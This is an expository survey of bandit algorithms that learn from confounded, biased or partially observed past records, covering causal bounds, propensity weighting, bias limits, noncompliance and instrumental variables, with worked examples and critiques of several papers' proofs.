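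Bareinboim and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary UCB. Their algorithm, UCB⁺, lowers each confidence bound to the arm's upper limit if it is too high, and raises it to the lower limit if it is too low. Its regret is at most

8 log T × Σ 1/gap(x) + 4.3 × Σ gap(x),

where the first sum covers only worse arms whose upper limit is at least μ_max and the second covers all worse arms. If every worse arm has a cap below μ_max, the first term disappears and the regret bound does not grow with T at all. For the two drugs and 10,000 patients, the bound is 1.3 with the cap and 247 without it. UCB⁺ achieves this with wider confidence radii, which make it rarer for the best arm's bound to fall below its mean. The price is a weaker guarantee when the cap doesn't help. With a gap of 0.3, as here, its main term would be about 17 times as large as that of B-kl-UCB.

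### What the simulations found

Zhang and Bareinboim simulated two arms whose true success rates are 66% for A and 36% for B. A hidden cause divides people into two groups, and everyone in the records chose the arm that was worse for their own group. In these records, 30% of people chose A and succeeded 10% of the time, while 70% chose B and succeeded 30% of the time. The records limit A's true success rate to between 3% and 73% and B's to between 21% and 51%, so B's upper limit is well below A's true rate. The learners had 5,000 records and played 5,000 rounds. The table shows their cumulative regret against always playing A, averaged over 200 runs.

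| | kl-UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the records | 17.97 | 8.14 |
| Pooling the records with its own trials | 1,499.70 | 1,499.99 |
| Using the records as limits | 0.47 | 1.14 |

Playing B in every round would give a regret of 0.30 × 5,000 = 1,500, so the learners that pooled the records almost never played A. kl-UCB played B about 60 times without the records and fewer than two times on average with the cap, including one compulsory play. The Thompson sampling version redraws each arm's value until it falls between the arm's limits. It also did well, but Zhang and Bareinboim left its regret analysis open.

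These figures come from a favourable case. In a technical report, Zhang and Bareinboim also describe a case with true rates of 52% and 38%, where the worse arm's cap is 0.58 and their theorem guarantees no improvement, but they did not include it in their simulations. Bareinboim and colleagues tested both kinds of case with 5,000 records from their clinic. When drug A cured 40% of patients and drug B 10%, B's cap was 0.30, and UCB⁺ settled on A almost immediately. When B cured 30%, its cap was 0.50, and UCB⁺ did about as well as an algorithm without records. The earlier clinic, where some physicians departed from their habit, is also an unhelpful case, because the records without ages bound drug B's cure rate between 0.18 and 0.44, and that cap is above drug A's 40%.

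Even data from a randomised trial may not help if the trial varied something the learner can't control. Zhang and Bareinboim consider a learner that can influence people's choices but not make them, such as a clinic that recommends a drug while patients decide which to take. Suppose a trial has shown that one drug cures 40% of patients and the other cures 20%. If every patient who could be cured took a drug that worked for them, at most 60% would recover, and at worst nobody would. The trial didn't test how patients respond to recommendations, so both recommendations have the same limits, 0 and 0.60. In simulations with these numbers, the limits made little difference. For kl-UCB, the regret was 23.70 with the limits and 22.51 without them, and for Thompson sampling it was 10.05 and 10.40.

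### How many arms can have a useful cap

For rewards of 0 or 1, an arm's upper limit is one minus the share of all records in which someone chose that arm and got a reward of 0. The limit is below μ_max only if this share exceeds the best arm's failure rate. In the worked example, 48% of all patients took drug B and did not recover, which exceeds drug A's failure rate of 30%, so drug B's upper limit is below μ_max.

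This restricts how many arms the method can help with. Failures across all arms can't exceed 100% of the records, so fewer than 1/(1 − μ_max) arms can have a useful cap. If the best arm succeeds 70% of the time, at most three arms can have one. If the best headline on a website attracts 5% of readers, at most one headline can have a useful cap, and only if the site showed it in more than 95% of the records. An arm that nobody chose has limits of 0 and 1. The method therefore suits problems with a few popular arms and high success rates.

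### Bandits with known mean bounds

Sharma, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *On Under-exploration in Bandits with Mean Bounds from Confounded Data*, study how a learner can use valid limits on each arm's mean, whatever their source. They observe that B-kl-UCB uses the lower limits only to discard arms, and they propose also using them to bound the variance of the best arm's rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ), which is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 but less than 0.05 at a mean of 0.95. If any arm has a lower limit of 0.95, the best arm's mean must be at least that high, so its rewards vary little even if the learner doesn't yet know which arm it is.

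Their algorithm, GLUE (Global Under-Explore), narrows the confidence radius of every arm once the highest lower limit on any arm's reward reaches about 0.78. The radius may then be too narrow for a bad arm, but that only makes the learner play it less. Only the best arm's confidence bound needs to stay above its mean. When the highest lower limit is 0.95, GLUE cuts the guaranteed amount of exploration by slightly more than half compared with UCB. However, the assumption-free formula gives a lower limit of 0.78 only if at least 78% of all records are successes with a single arm.

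Sharma and colleagues conclude that GLUE can beat the lower bound on exploration described above. In their example, one arm has a true mean of 0.96 and a known lower limit of 0.95 on that mean, and the other has a mean of 0.20 and no useful limits. The lower bound requires regret of at least about 0.36 log T in the long run, but their guarantee for GLUE is 0.30 log T. They infer that the lower bound doesn't apply to bandits with mean bounds.

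The error is in the guarantee, whose proof takes an inequality for how far an average can stray from its mean and applies it to larger deviations than the inequality covers. Suppose the second arm's mean is 0.97, which makes it the better arm. If its first n plays all fail, GLUE doesn't return to it until log T is about 4n. This has probability 0.03^n, so the chance that GLUE is still not playing the arm after T rounds is roughly T^(−0.87). The expected regret therefore grows at least roughly like T^0.13, which eventually overtakes any multiple of log T. This loss is negligible over any realistic number of rounds, so it doesn't undermine GLUE's good results in simulations, but the lower bound still holds.

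### Records from an expert

Sharma and colleagues also derive narrower limits by assuming that the records come from an expert who saw every relevant factor and always played the best arm for each case. The learner sees only some of those factors, or none. Their example is a clot-dissolving stroke drug that works very well within three hours of the first symptoms but can be harmful later. If the records omit the time since onset, the drug looks better than it would be in a region where patients take longer to reach a hospital.

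The learner also has to know two gaps that hold in every situation: the best arm beats the second-best by at least d, and it beats the worst by at most D. Whenever the expert chose another arm, arm x would then have earned between d and D less than that arm on average. If m is the average recorded reward, this gives an upper limit of

m − d (1 − P(x))

and a lower limit of

P(x) E[Y | x] + Σ_{k≠x} max(0, P(k) (E[Y | k] − D)).

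Assuming an expert can tighten the limits considerably, even with d = 0 and D = 1, which place no restriction on the gaps. In the worked example, 24% + 12% = 36% of patients recovered, so neither drug could cure more than 36% if everyone took it. Without any assumptions, the upper limits were 84% and 52%. The formulas also cover arms that the expert never chose, and they can rule out an arm before play begins. For example, if the expert chose A in 80% of cases and the gap between A and B is always between 0.1 and 0.3, then A is better on average by at least 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.02, which rules out B.

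The arm an expert chooses most often can have a lower average reward than another arm. In one of Sharma and colleagues' synthetic examples, arm 1 is best in 95% of cases, but by at most half a percentage point. In the other 5%, arm 1 succeeds 30% of the time and arm 2 always succeeds. Arm 2 therefore has the higher average success rate, 99.1% compared with 95.9%.

If the people in the records were not experts, the limits can be badly wrong. Gamblers in the two-machine casino always chose the worse machine and won 15% of the time, so the formula would cap both machines at 15% or less, although each pays out 30%. An invalid cap on the best arm can keep a learner from ever settling on it.

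Sharma and colleagues' experiment with film ratings doesn't test this assumption about experts. They took the MovieLens dataset of about a million ratings from 6,000 users and filled in the missing ratings with a statistical model. They generated the confounded records themselves, treating occupation as visible and age and gender as hidden, and dropped users whose ratings were too low for every film. The highest lower limits on reward were at least 0.877, which is high enough for GLUE to use its narrower radii.

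### Small samples and unrepresentative records

These limits describe the whole population, but the learner has only a sample from it. Widening the estimated limits slightly is usually enough to allow for sampling error. With 5,000 records, raising drug B's estimated cap from 0.52 to 0.55 reduces the chance that it is below the correct upper limit to at most e^(−9), or about 0.00012. Sharma and colleagues note that if an arm's limits are wrong with probability p, this adds at most pT to the regret over T rounds. Here, that is about 1.2 over 10,000 rounds.

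Missing records widen the limits. If a fifth of the patients left no record and the clinic knows nothing about them, recorded failures on drug B make up only 0.8 × 48% = 38% of all patients, so drug B's cap rises to 62%, still below drug A's 70%. In *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data*, Huang and Wu (2023) derive limits for records with both hidden common causes and selection bias, and show that these limits can reduce regret with or without contexts.

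*Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) handles bias from any source by giving the learner, for each arm, a limit on the difference between the recorded mean and the true one. When the bias comes from hidden causes, this limit can be computed from the records. For example, Drug B's recorded rate is 0.20 and its true rate is between 0.12 and 0.52, so the difference is at most 0.32. When the population has changed since the records were collected, the limit has to come from outside knowledge about the change, because the size of the change can't be measured from the records.

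## Click logs and other past records: correcting bias before play begins

Limits on each arm's reward are useful when past records don't show why each choice was made, but many records give some of this information. A website's log may include the user features that guided its choice of advertisement, and a learner can use these to remove the bias before it starts to play. Records can also help if they include only some of these features, or if the bias is known to be small.

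### An advertiser's click log

In *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2020) give the example of a company that can place an advertisement below a video or an image. Half of its users like videos. In a log of 400 past users, those who like videos mostly saw the advertisement below a video, because they subscribed to more videos.

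| | Below a video | Below an image |
|---|---|---|
| Like videos | 15 of 150 click (10%) | 6 of 50 click (12%) |
| Dislike videos | 1 of 50 clicks (2%) | 6 of 150 click (4%) |
| All | 16 of 200 click (8%) | 12 of 200 click (6%) |

The image placement does better in both groups but worse overall. Back-door adjustment for taste gives 6% for the video placement and 8% for the image placement. The true rates in the example are 6% and 9%.

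Matching gets the same result from individual records. To estimate the video placement, it draws a user type from the population, finds a record of a user of that type who saw the advertisement below a video, and uses that record once. Half of the draws require a user who dislikes videos, and the log has only 50 such records, so matching has to stop after about 100 draws. The remaining 100 records all come from people who like videos, and using them would bring the bias back.

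Inverse-propensity weighting keeps every record and weights it by one divided by its propensity score, which is the probability that a user of that type received that arm. For the video placement, the score is 75% among users who like videos and 25% among those who don't, so their records get weights of 4/3 and 4, respectively. Each group then has a total weight of 200, and the weighted click rate is (15 × 4/3 + 1 × 4) / 400 = 6%.

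Unequal weights make the average less precise. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 400² / (150 × (4/3)² + 50 × 4²) = 150, so the weighted average of the 200 records is as precise as an average of 150 equally weighted ones, compared with about 100 for matching.

Both methods require the log to include every common cause of the placement and the click. They can also give the wrong answer by chance when the log is small. If four of the 50 users in the smallest group had clicked instead of one, the adjusted rate for the video placement would have been 9%, and the company would have chosen the wrong arm.

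### Corrected records as free trials

Ye and colleagues therefore use the corrected records to give a bandit algorithm a head start, then let it keep learning. With matching, their method works as follows.

1. Before each real round, draw a user type from the population and have the algorithm choose an arm.
2. If the log has a matching record, give the algorithm its result, delete the record and go back to step 1.
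3. Otherwise, have the algorithm choose an arm for the real user, and update it with the result.

With weighting, step 2 returns the arm's weighted average instead, once for each effective record.

The algorithm treats these virtual plays like any others, so its usual regret bound covers the virtual and real plays together. Subtracting the regret of the virtual plays, which cost nobody anything, leaves a bound for the real ones. For UCB with weighting, the cumulative regret against the best single arm is at most

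Σ gap(a) × (4.3 + max{0, 8 log(T + N) / gap(a)² − N_a}),

where the sum covers the worse arms, N_a is the effective number of records for arm a, and N is the total for all arms. Each effective record of a worse arm saves one play of that arm. With enough of them, the bound no longer grows with T.

For a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 rounds, "enough" is about 830 effective records. In the advertising example the gap is 0.03, which raises the number to more than 100,000. The log has only 400 records, so the formula's limit on bad plays exceeds the number of users. The evidence for the method in this example therefore comes from Ye and colleagues' calculation of each strategy's expected loss over 10,000 users.

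| Strategy | Clicks lost compared with always using the image placement |
|---|---|
| Choose by the raw averages in the log | 225.6 |
| Choose by the adjusted averages | 52.3 |
| Randomise the first 4,000 users, then choose | 60.1 |
| Start UCB with the corrected records | 5.6 |

A permanent wrong choice loses 300 clicks, so these figures imply that choosing by the raw averages gives the wrong placement for about 75% of possible logs, and choosing by the adjusted averages does so for about 17%. Continued learning corrects most of the remaining mistakes. But the comparison doesn't include a bandit algorithm that starts without a log, so it doesn't show how much the log contributed to the last result.

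### Tests on news clicks and with hidden confounders

In one set of tests, Ye and colleagues used 100,000 rows of real data from Yahoo's news recommendations. Each row contains six user features, the candidate articles, the article Yahoo chose and whether the user clicked. They used 20% of the rows as past records and the rest to supply results during play. Their contextual method combines linear regression on the records with LinUCB, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm that assumes rewards are linear in the features. It earned 21.1% more reward than LinUCB without records and 10.0% more than regression on the records alone. (The paper's introduction describes the 21.1% as a reduction in regret.) Combining both sources of data therefore helped, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of correcting bias.

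In a second test on the same data, Ye and colleagues added selection bias. They deleted 90% of the past rows with a click for the three articles with the highest click rates, and 90% of the past rows without a click for all other articles. UCB with weighting had the lowest regret of the methods they compared, which included UCB started from raw averages and two kinds of supervised learning.

The weighting probably didn't produce this result by correcting the bias. If 5% of users click on an article, deleting 90% of the clicks leaves a recorded rate of about 0.5%, and the rate falls by a similar factor in every group of users. Weighting by user features can't repair that, because the deletions depended on the clicks themselves. The weighting may have helped by counting the records as fewer plays, so the learner corrects its bad starting estimates sooner.

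The tests with hidden confounders used simulated data. When Ye and colleagues hid some of the user features, regret was higher than with all features visible, but it did not rise steadily with the number hidden. In another simulation, two arms had mean rewards of 0 and 0.5, and the records overstated the worse arm's reward. With no bias or a bias of 0.3, the combined method beat both UCB without records and a choice based on the records alone. With a bias of 0.9, ignoring the records was better, and adding more of them increased regret.

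This pattern fits a condition that Ye and colleagues derive for biased records. The records lower the regret bound if their bias toward each worse arm, relative to the best one, is smaller than the true gap between the two, so that the best arm still ranks first in the corrected records. Otherwise, the bound grows in proportion to the number of records for the worse arm.

That bound is too low when the records are misleading, because it leaves out how long bad records of the best arm can stop a learner from playing it. In the earlier clinic simulation, a UCB learner pooled 1,000 recorded failures of the better drug with its own trials, and so avoided that drug. Virtual plays don't help, because whenever the algorithm chooses that drug, it receives another recorded failure instead of a real trial. For those records, the formula bounds the regret after a million patients at about 5,200, but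 giving everyone the worse drug, which cures 30% of patients instead of 40%, would lose 100,000 cures.

### Records that lack part of the context

Sometimes the learner can see information that is missing from the past records. Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*, describe a hospital with many chemotherapy records that omit patients' socioeconomic details because of privacy rules. Those details may have influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The hospital does have them for new patients.

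Their model assumes that each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of d features, with unknown weights for each arm. The records show L of these features. Take a drug whose reward is w₁ × (visible feature) + w₂ × (hidden feature). Someone who fits a line through the origin to the records, using only the visible feature, gets a slope that mixes the two weights:

slope = w₁ + r × w₂.

Here r measures how closely the hidden feature follows the visible one among patients who received the drug. It is the average product of the two features divided by the average square of the visible one.

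The slope is a biased estimate of w₁, but the equation is still correct. If the slope is 0.7 and r is 0.5, then w₁ + 0.5 w₂ = 0.7. The true weights lie somewhere on this line, which includes the pairs (0.7, 0), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.2, 1), and the learner only has to find out where. Suppose new patients for whom both features equal 1 have an average reward of 0.9. Then w₁ + w₂ = 0.9, and the two equations give w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4. Without the records, the learner would also have needed results from patients with a different mix of features.

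In general, the records supply L linear equations for each arm, leaving its weights free to vary in d − L directions. Tennenholtz and colleagues' algorithm fixes the part of the weights that the equations determine and estimates the rest from new patients. In each round, it adds a confidence bonus for the undetermined directions to each arm's estimated reward and plays the arm with the highest total. If the equations are exact, the cumulative regret against the best policy that uses all features is of order (d − L)√(KT), up to logarithmic factors. With 30 features, 25 of them in the records, this bound is a sixth of what it would be without the records.

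Finding r is difficult because it depends on the missing feature and on how physicians used to choose. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume that the learner can ask the old decision-maker what they would have done for each new patient. From the answers and the patients' full details, the learner can work out how the features were related among recipients of each treatment. As in the casinos, the learner needs to know somebody's inclination, but here it uses the answer only to interpret old records. Asking is easy if the old decision-maker was a program, such as an earlier traffic-light controller.

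Estimating r in this way multiplies the regret bound by a further factor, which in the worst case is of order (L(d − L))^(1/4) divided by the share of records from the rarest arm. With 25 of 30 features visible and 30 equally common arms, that factor is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is far more than the sixfold reduction.

The results were more encouraging in simulations with 30 arms, 30 features and a million artificial records. Using the records substantially reduced regret, even when the learner had to estimate the relationship between visible and hidden features. But the simulated rewards followed the linear model exactly.

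### A stated limit on the bias

A learner can also use old records without explaining their bias. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, the conference version of *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data*, need only the limit mentioned earlier on the difference between an arm's recorded and true means, written V(a). Their algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates two upper confidence bounds for each arm:

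- the usual one, from the learner's own plays;
- a pooled one, which averages the plays and the records together, adds a confidence radius based on their combined number, and then adds V(a) times the records' share of the pool.

It takes the lower of the two and plays the arm for which this is highest.

Suppose an arm has averaged 0.40 in 100 plays and 0.30 in 1,500 records. With UCB1's confidence radius and 10,000 rounds, the learner's own plays give an upper bound of 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83. The pooled average is about 0.31, with a radius of 0.11. If V is 0.05, the pooled bound is about 0.46, so the records rule out the possibility that the arm is very good. If V is 0.5, the pooled bound is 0.88, which is higher than 0.83, so the algorithm ignores the records.

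Cheung and Lyu prove that the records of a worse arm reduce the regret bound by about

(number of records) × gap × (1 − ω/gap)², where ω = V + recorded mean − true mean.

If ω is larger than the gap, the reduction is zero. With a gap of 0.3, V = 0.1 and unbiased records, each record is worth 0.44 of a play. If the records instead understate the worse arm's reward by 0.1, ω is zero and each record is worth a full play, because the error pushes the learner away from an arm it should avoid. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) also simulates this kind of "beneficial bias", with records that overstate the best arm's reward and understate the others'.

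Cheung and Lyu also prove a lower bound for normally distributed rewards with nearly the same saving, so no algorithm that performs reasonably on every problem allowed by the limits can gain much more from the records. In the worst case over all gaps, records improve on the standard √(KT) rate only if V is small compared with √(K/T), which is about three percentage points for ten arms and 10,000 rounds.

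Without a limit V on the records' bias, an algorithm can't safely gain from using them. Cheung and Lyu's proof compares two problems with identical records, in which arm 1 looks slightly better than arm 2. The records are right in the first problem, but in the second, arm 2 has become the better arm. An algorithm that uses the records to do clearly better than UCB on the first problem must play arm 2 very rarely. It therefore can't discover in time that arm 2 is better in the second problem, and its regret there grows faster than √T. This holds even with an unlimited number of records. The learner can't tune V during play either, because finding out whether the records are wrong requires the plays that the records were supposed to save.

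Cheung and Lyu tested MIN-UCB only in simulations, with four arms and normally distributed rewards. It beat UCB when V was small and matched it when V was large. An algorithm that always used the pooled bound did badly when V was large.

### What a causal model adds to a bias limit

The advertising log shows the difference between the two approaches. In a very large log collected in the same way, the raw click rates would be 8.5% for the video placement and 6.5% for the image placement, compared with true rates of 6% and 9%. Both raw rates are off by 2.5 percentage points, so that is the smallest valid limit V. For the video placement, ω is then 2.5 + 8.5 − 6 = 5 points. This exceeds the 3-point gap between the true rates, so a learner given the raw rates and this limit would save nothing.

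A learner that also knows users' tastes, and knows that taste is the only common cause, can calculate each arm's bias and remove it. V is then zero for the corrected rates, and each effective record of the video placement saves about one play. The causal model gives the size and direction of each arm's bias, whereas a limit gives only its maximum size.

However, a limit V covers more kinds of error than adjusting for common causes does. In Cheung and Lyu's motivating example, a company launches a product in Singapore and has past sales data from the United States. Correcting the American records for every common cause of price and sales would still leave differences between the two countries. A learner can combine the approaches by first adjusting for the causes it has measured and then setting V to cover the remaining error. It can't confirm the list of common causes or the value of V from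 the records alone.

### How much history is enough?

Three studies from 2026 examine how far a learner should rely on past data that have no hidden confounding. Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, point out that exploration may not be worthwhile if play lasts only a short time. Their algorithm, LinOtO, switches between an optimistic choice, the action with the highest upper confidence bound, and a pessimistic choice, the action with the highest lower bound. It sets a baseline slightly below the lower bound of the action that looks safest in the records. It makes the optimistic choice only if the average guaranteed reward of all its actions so far, including this one, would stay above the baseline. Otherwise it makes the pessimistic choice and builds up a surplus for later exploration.

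With d features, n rounds and m records, LinOtO's regret against the best action is at most of order d√n, plus a term that hardly grows with n. Compared with the average reward of the actions in the records, it loses at most on the order of d/√m per round. In simulations with 100 actions, 20 features and 100 records that excluded the best action, LinOtO stayed close to the purely pessimistic learner over 1,000 rounds. Over 8,000 rounds, it explored more and resembled the optimistic learner. When the records included the best action, the purely pessimistic learner did best, with almost no regret. Each result is an average of only five runs.

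The pessimistic choice is safe only if the records are unbiased, because its lower bound accounts for random variation but not confounding. Given the advertising log and no data on users' tastes, the pessimistic choice would be the video placement.

Pillai (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits*, asks how many past records a company needs before it should use a model fitted in advance instead of learning online. The data come from a randomised trial by the advertising company Criteo, in which 85% of users saw an advertisement. The test replays the records of 100,000 of these users with a budget of $5,000 and simulated advertising costs. If an algorithm's decision matches what happened to a user in the trial, the test counts the user's real outcome. Otherwise, it skips that user. The online algorithm starts with no records. It shows the advertisement if the estimated effect per dollar,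 plus a random exploration bonus, is above a threshold that rises when the budget is being spent too fast.

| Past records | Conversions with the model fitted in advance | Conversions with online learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 49.4 |
| 5,000 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| 7,500 | 71.1 | 49.4 |
| 10,000 | 76.6 | 49.4 |
| 50,000 | 107.0 | 49.4 |

These are averages over 20 runs. A conversion is a purchase or similar action by a user who saw the advertisement. Pillai puts the crossover at 7,500 records, where a one-sided test gives p = 0.043. The 95% confidence interval for the difference at that point runs from −0.1 to 45.7, which includes zero, so it is safer to place the crossover between 5,000 and 10,000 records.

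A bigger problem is that the measure of success includes conversions that would have happened without advertising. In the trial, 0.31% of users who saw the advertisement converted, compared with 0.20% of those who did not, so about two thirds of the conversions in the table would be expected without any advertising. Pillai argues that this doesn't affect the rankings because such conversions number at most 100, but no method in the study produced more than 107 in total. A history of 7,500 users also contains only about two conversions in the control group, far too few to estimate how the effect of advertising varies between users. The fitted model may be finding people who would have converted anyway. The crossover also applies only to randomised records. An ordinary click log with hidden confounders might never be good enough, whatever its size.

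Pillai leaves a method that starts with past data and continues to learn for future work. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, test such warm starts using past A/B tests, which are randomised trials of two or more options. They first use the trial data to estimate how well several contextual bandit policies would do, combining outcome predictions with a correction based on inverse-propensity weighting. They then start the policies with what they learned from that data.

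In one simulation, the old trial had 3,000 participants in three groups. In the first group, one treatment succeeded 80% of the time and the other 10%. Both succeeded half the time in the second group, and the first group's rates were reversed in the third. Over 500 new rounds, giving everybody the same treatment produced about 117 fewer successes than the best policy, while the warm-started policies produced between 0 and 6 fewer. In a simulation without context, always giving the better treatment was already optimal, so adaptive policies brought no benefit.

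Alves and colleagues tested these warm starts in a simulator with exactly the same success rates as the old trial, which they describe as a best case. For real data, they only estimated how policies would have performed. Adaptive policies looked clearly better for Criteo's advertising trial, but not for an email marketing trial with 64,000 customers or a job-training dataset with 614 people. They did not run the same policies from a cold start, so their simulations don't show how many more successes came from using the old trial's data.

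## Patients who do not follow their assigned treatment

Most learners discussed so far could carry out whichever arm they chose. A clinic can assign a drug, but the patient decides whether to take it. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) cites an estimate that about half of patients with chronic illnesses don't take their prescribed medication.

In each round, therefore, the learner assigns a treatment Z and the patient takes a treatment X. The effect of assignment is the difference in outcomes between patients the clinic assigned to different drugs, whichever drug they took. The effect of treatment is the difference between the outcomes that would occur under do(X = A) and do(X = B).

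### Compliers, always-takers and never-takers

Suppose a clinic assigns each patient either a new drug, A, or an old drug, B. Compliers take the drug they are assigned. Always-takers take A whatever they are assigned, and never-takers take B. Defiers take the drug they were not assigned, but this clinic has none. The table shows how often each type recovers on each drug.

| | Share of patients | Drug A | Drug B |
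|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Always-takers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Never-takers | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| If everyone took the drug | | 46% | 57% |
| If the clinic assigned it to everyone | | 58% | 53% |

Assigning A gives better results than assigning B, even though patients would do better on average if they all took B. Never-takers would do badly on A, but they refuse it. The assignment changes only what compliers take. Compliers are half of the patients and gain 10 points from A, so assigning A raises the overall average by 5 points.

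The clinic can't sort its patients into these types because it never observes what a patient would have done under the other assignment. Someone who takes A when assigned to it may be a complier or an always-taker. The clinic also sees what a patient does only after making the assignment, whereas in the casinos the learner observed each player's intent before choosing a machine.

### Learning from the assigned or the received treatment

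After each patient, the learner has to decide which arm's average to update. Della Penna and colleagues compare three rules:

- *Chosen* credits the result to the treatment the learner assigned.
- *Actual* credits it to the treatment the patient took.
- *Comply* uses the result only if the two agree.

Under Chosen, the problem is an ordinary bandit problem whose arms are assignments, so the usual regret bounds hold against the best single assignment.

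Actual can learn faster than Chosen if each drug works equally well for every type. If A cured 60% and B cured 40% of each type in the clinic above, Actual would compare 60% with 40%. Chosen would compare 54% with 44%, because some patients in each group take the other drug. Chosen's gap is half as large, so detecting it takes about four times as many patients.

However, Actual can also favour a harmful treatment. In one of Della Penna and colleagues' simulations, half the patients are rich and half are poor. The treatment lowers the chance of a good outcome from 100% to 75% for rich patients, who always take it, and from 50% to 25% for poor patients, who take it only when it is recommended. When the treatment is recommended to half the patients, Actual favours it because 58% of those who took it have good outcomes, compared with 50% of those who didn't. Comply rates the two options equally,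 at 50%. Only Chosen correctly favours not recommending the treatment, which gives 62.5% good outcomes, compared with 50% when it is recommended.

### Two hybrid algorithms

Della Penna and colleagues combine the rules so that a learner can benefit from compliance data without relying on it. Their first algorithm, HierarchicalBandit, runs three learners, one for each rule, and a fourth that chooses which one to follow in each round. The fourth uses EXP3, a bandit algorithm that doesn't assume fixed reward distributions, because the rewards from following each of the other three change as they learn.

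The stated regret bound is of order √(kT log k) against the best single assignment of k treatments, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that the Chosen learner improves at its usual speed, even though that learner updates only in rounds when the top level follows it. If early results lead the top level to follow it less often, it takes longer to improve. Regular exploration at the top level would still keep regret growing more slowly than T, but the proof doesn't establish the √T rate.

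The second algorithm, ThompsonBounded, is better justified. It draws two arms from a Thompson sampler that learns under Chosen. If the draws agree, it plays a third draw from the same sampler. If they disagree, it uses HierarchicalBandit's choice. When the sampler picks the best arm 95% of the time, the draws disagree in at most 10% of rounds. Poor choices based on compliance data can therefore increase the sampler's regret by at most a constant factor, so regret still grows like log T.

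Della Penna and colleagues tested both on data from the International Stroke Trial, in which 19,422 patients received aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They simulated 10,000 patients at a time and counted how many more survived 14 days than under random assignment.

| | Extra survivors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling under Chosen | 7.9 | 7.2 to 8.7 |
| ThompsonBounded | 8.9 | 8.1 to 9.7 |
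| HierarchicalBandit | 9.2 | 8.3 to 10.0 |

The gain is about one life per 10,000 patients, and the intervals overlap. Actual did better than either hybrid, but it has no guarantee. The data didn't record which treatment noncompliers took, so for the aspirin trial Della Penna and colleagues assumed that noncompliers took the opposite of what they were assigned. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) calls this kind of assumption unrealistic. For instance, a patient who misses several doses of aspirin has still taken some.

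### Assignment as an instrument

To estimate the effect of the treatment itself, a learner can use the assignment as an instrument. This requires three conditions:

- The assignment changes which treatment people take (relevance).
- It affects the outcome only through the treatment they take (exclusion).
- It is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome (unconfoundedness).

Random assignment ensures the third condition, and so does a bandit algorithm that chooses from past results without knowing the next patient's type. A placebo helps with the second condition, exclusion, because patients then can't react to the assignment itself. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) applies these conditions to a system that recommends how to allocate medicines. A government randomly chose where to use the system, and assignment to it raised a measure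 of compliance with its recommendations by 0.89, so relevance was clear. Exclusion had to rest on an argument that assignment could affect consumption only through compliance.

In the two-drug clinic, a trial with 100 patients in each group would on average give these results.

| | Take A | Take B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to A | 40 of 70 recover | 18 of 30 recover | 58 of 100 recover |
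| Assigned to B | 10 of 20 recover | 43 of 80 recover | 53 of 100 recover |

Comparing patients by the drug they took makes A and B look equally good, at about 55.5% each. The instrumental-variable estimate instead divides the effect of assignment on recovery by its effect on take-up of A: (58 − 53) / (70 − 20) = 0.10. This is the compliers' gain from A, which can be much larger than the effect of assignment. *Instrumental Variables with Time-Varying Exposure* (Angrist, Ferman and colleagues, 2025) found that heart procedures improved compliers' quality of life markedly more, and for longer, than the trial's comparison by assignment had suggested.

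### Instrument-armed bandits

Kallus (2017), in *Instrument-Armed Bandits*, extends this calculation to any number of treatments and uses it during play. If a and b are the recovery rates on the two drugs, the clinic's trial gives two equations:

0.7a + 0.3b = 0.58 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.53.

The solution is a = 0.61 and b = 0.51. With more treatments, the learner solves the same kind of system with one equation per assignment. This corresponds to two-stage least squares, which first predicts the treatment from the assignment and then regresses the outcome on the predicted treatment.

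The equations are correct if the average difference between any two treatments is the same for every compliance type, a condition Kallus calls homogeneity. This condition fails in the clinic, so the solution ranks the drugs in the wrong order for the population, where the true rates are 46% and 57%. It still gets the compliers' 10-point gain right.

Regret now depends on the benchmark. In the clinic, always assigning A cures 58% of patients and has zero regret against the best assignment. Its regret is negative against giving everyone the best single drug, which would cure 57%. Giving each type its best drug would cure 62%. Neither assignment can match that, so every algorithm's regret against this benchmark grows in proportion to T. Kallus therefore proposes compliers' regret, which counts only rounds with a complier and compares the result with the best treatment for compliers.

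With two treatments and no defiers, Kallus proves that compliers' regret equals regret against the best assignment, so an ordinary bandit algorithm controls both. With three treatments, the two regrets can differ. Suppose drugs 1, 2 and 3 cure 80%, 60% and 30% of every type of patient. Patients accept drugs 2 and 3, but half of those assigned to drug 1 take drug 3 instead. Assigning drug 1 then cures 55% of patients, and assigning drug 2 cures 60%. A learner that settles on drug 2 loses 0.20 per complier, or 0.10 per patient on average. A learner that settles on drug 1 loses 0.05 per patient against the best assignment. When no single assignment minimizes both regrets, at least one of them must grow in proportion to T.

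Kallus's fixed-schedule algorithm is designed to keep compliers' regret low. In round t, it assigns any treatment that has had fewer than log(t)/α assignments. Otherwise, it solves the equations and assigns the treatment with the highest estimated reward. Compliers' regret then grows like log T if homogeneity holds, the equations have a unique solution and α is small enough. For the three drugs and 10,000 patients, the theorem requires at least about 1,150 assignments of each drug. Kallus considers the bounds conservative and explored a twentieth as much in simulations. A version that sets α from the data has no guarantee.

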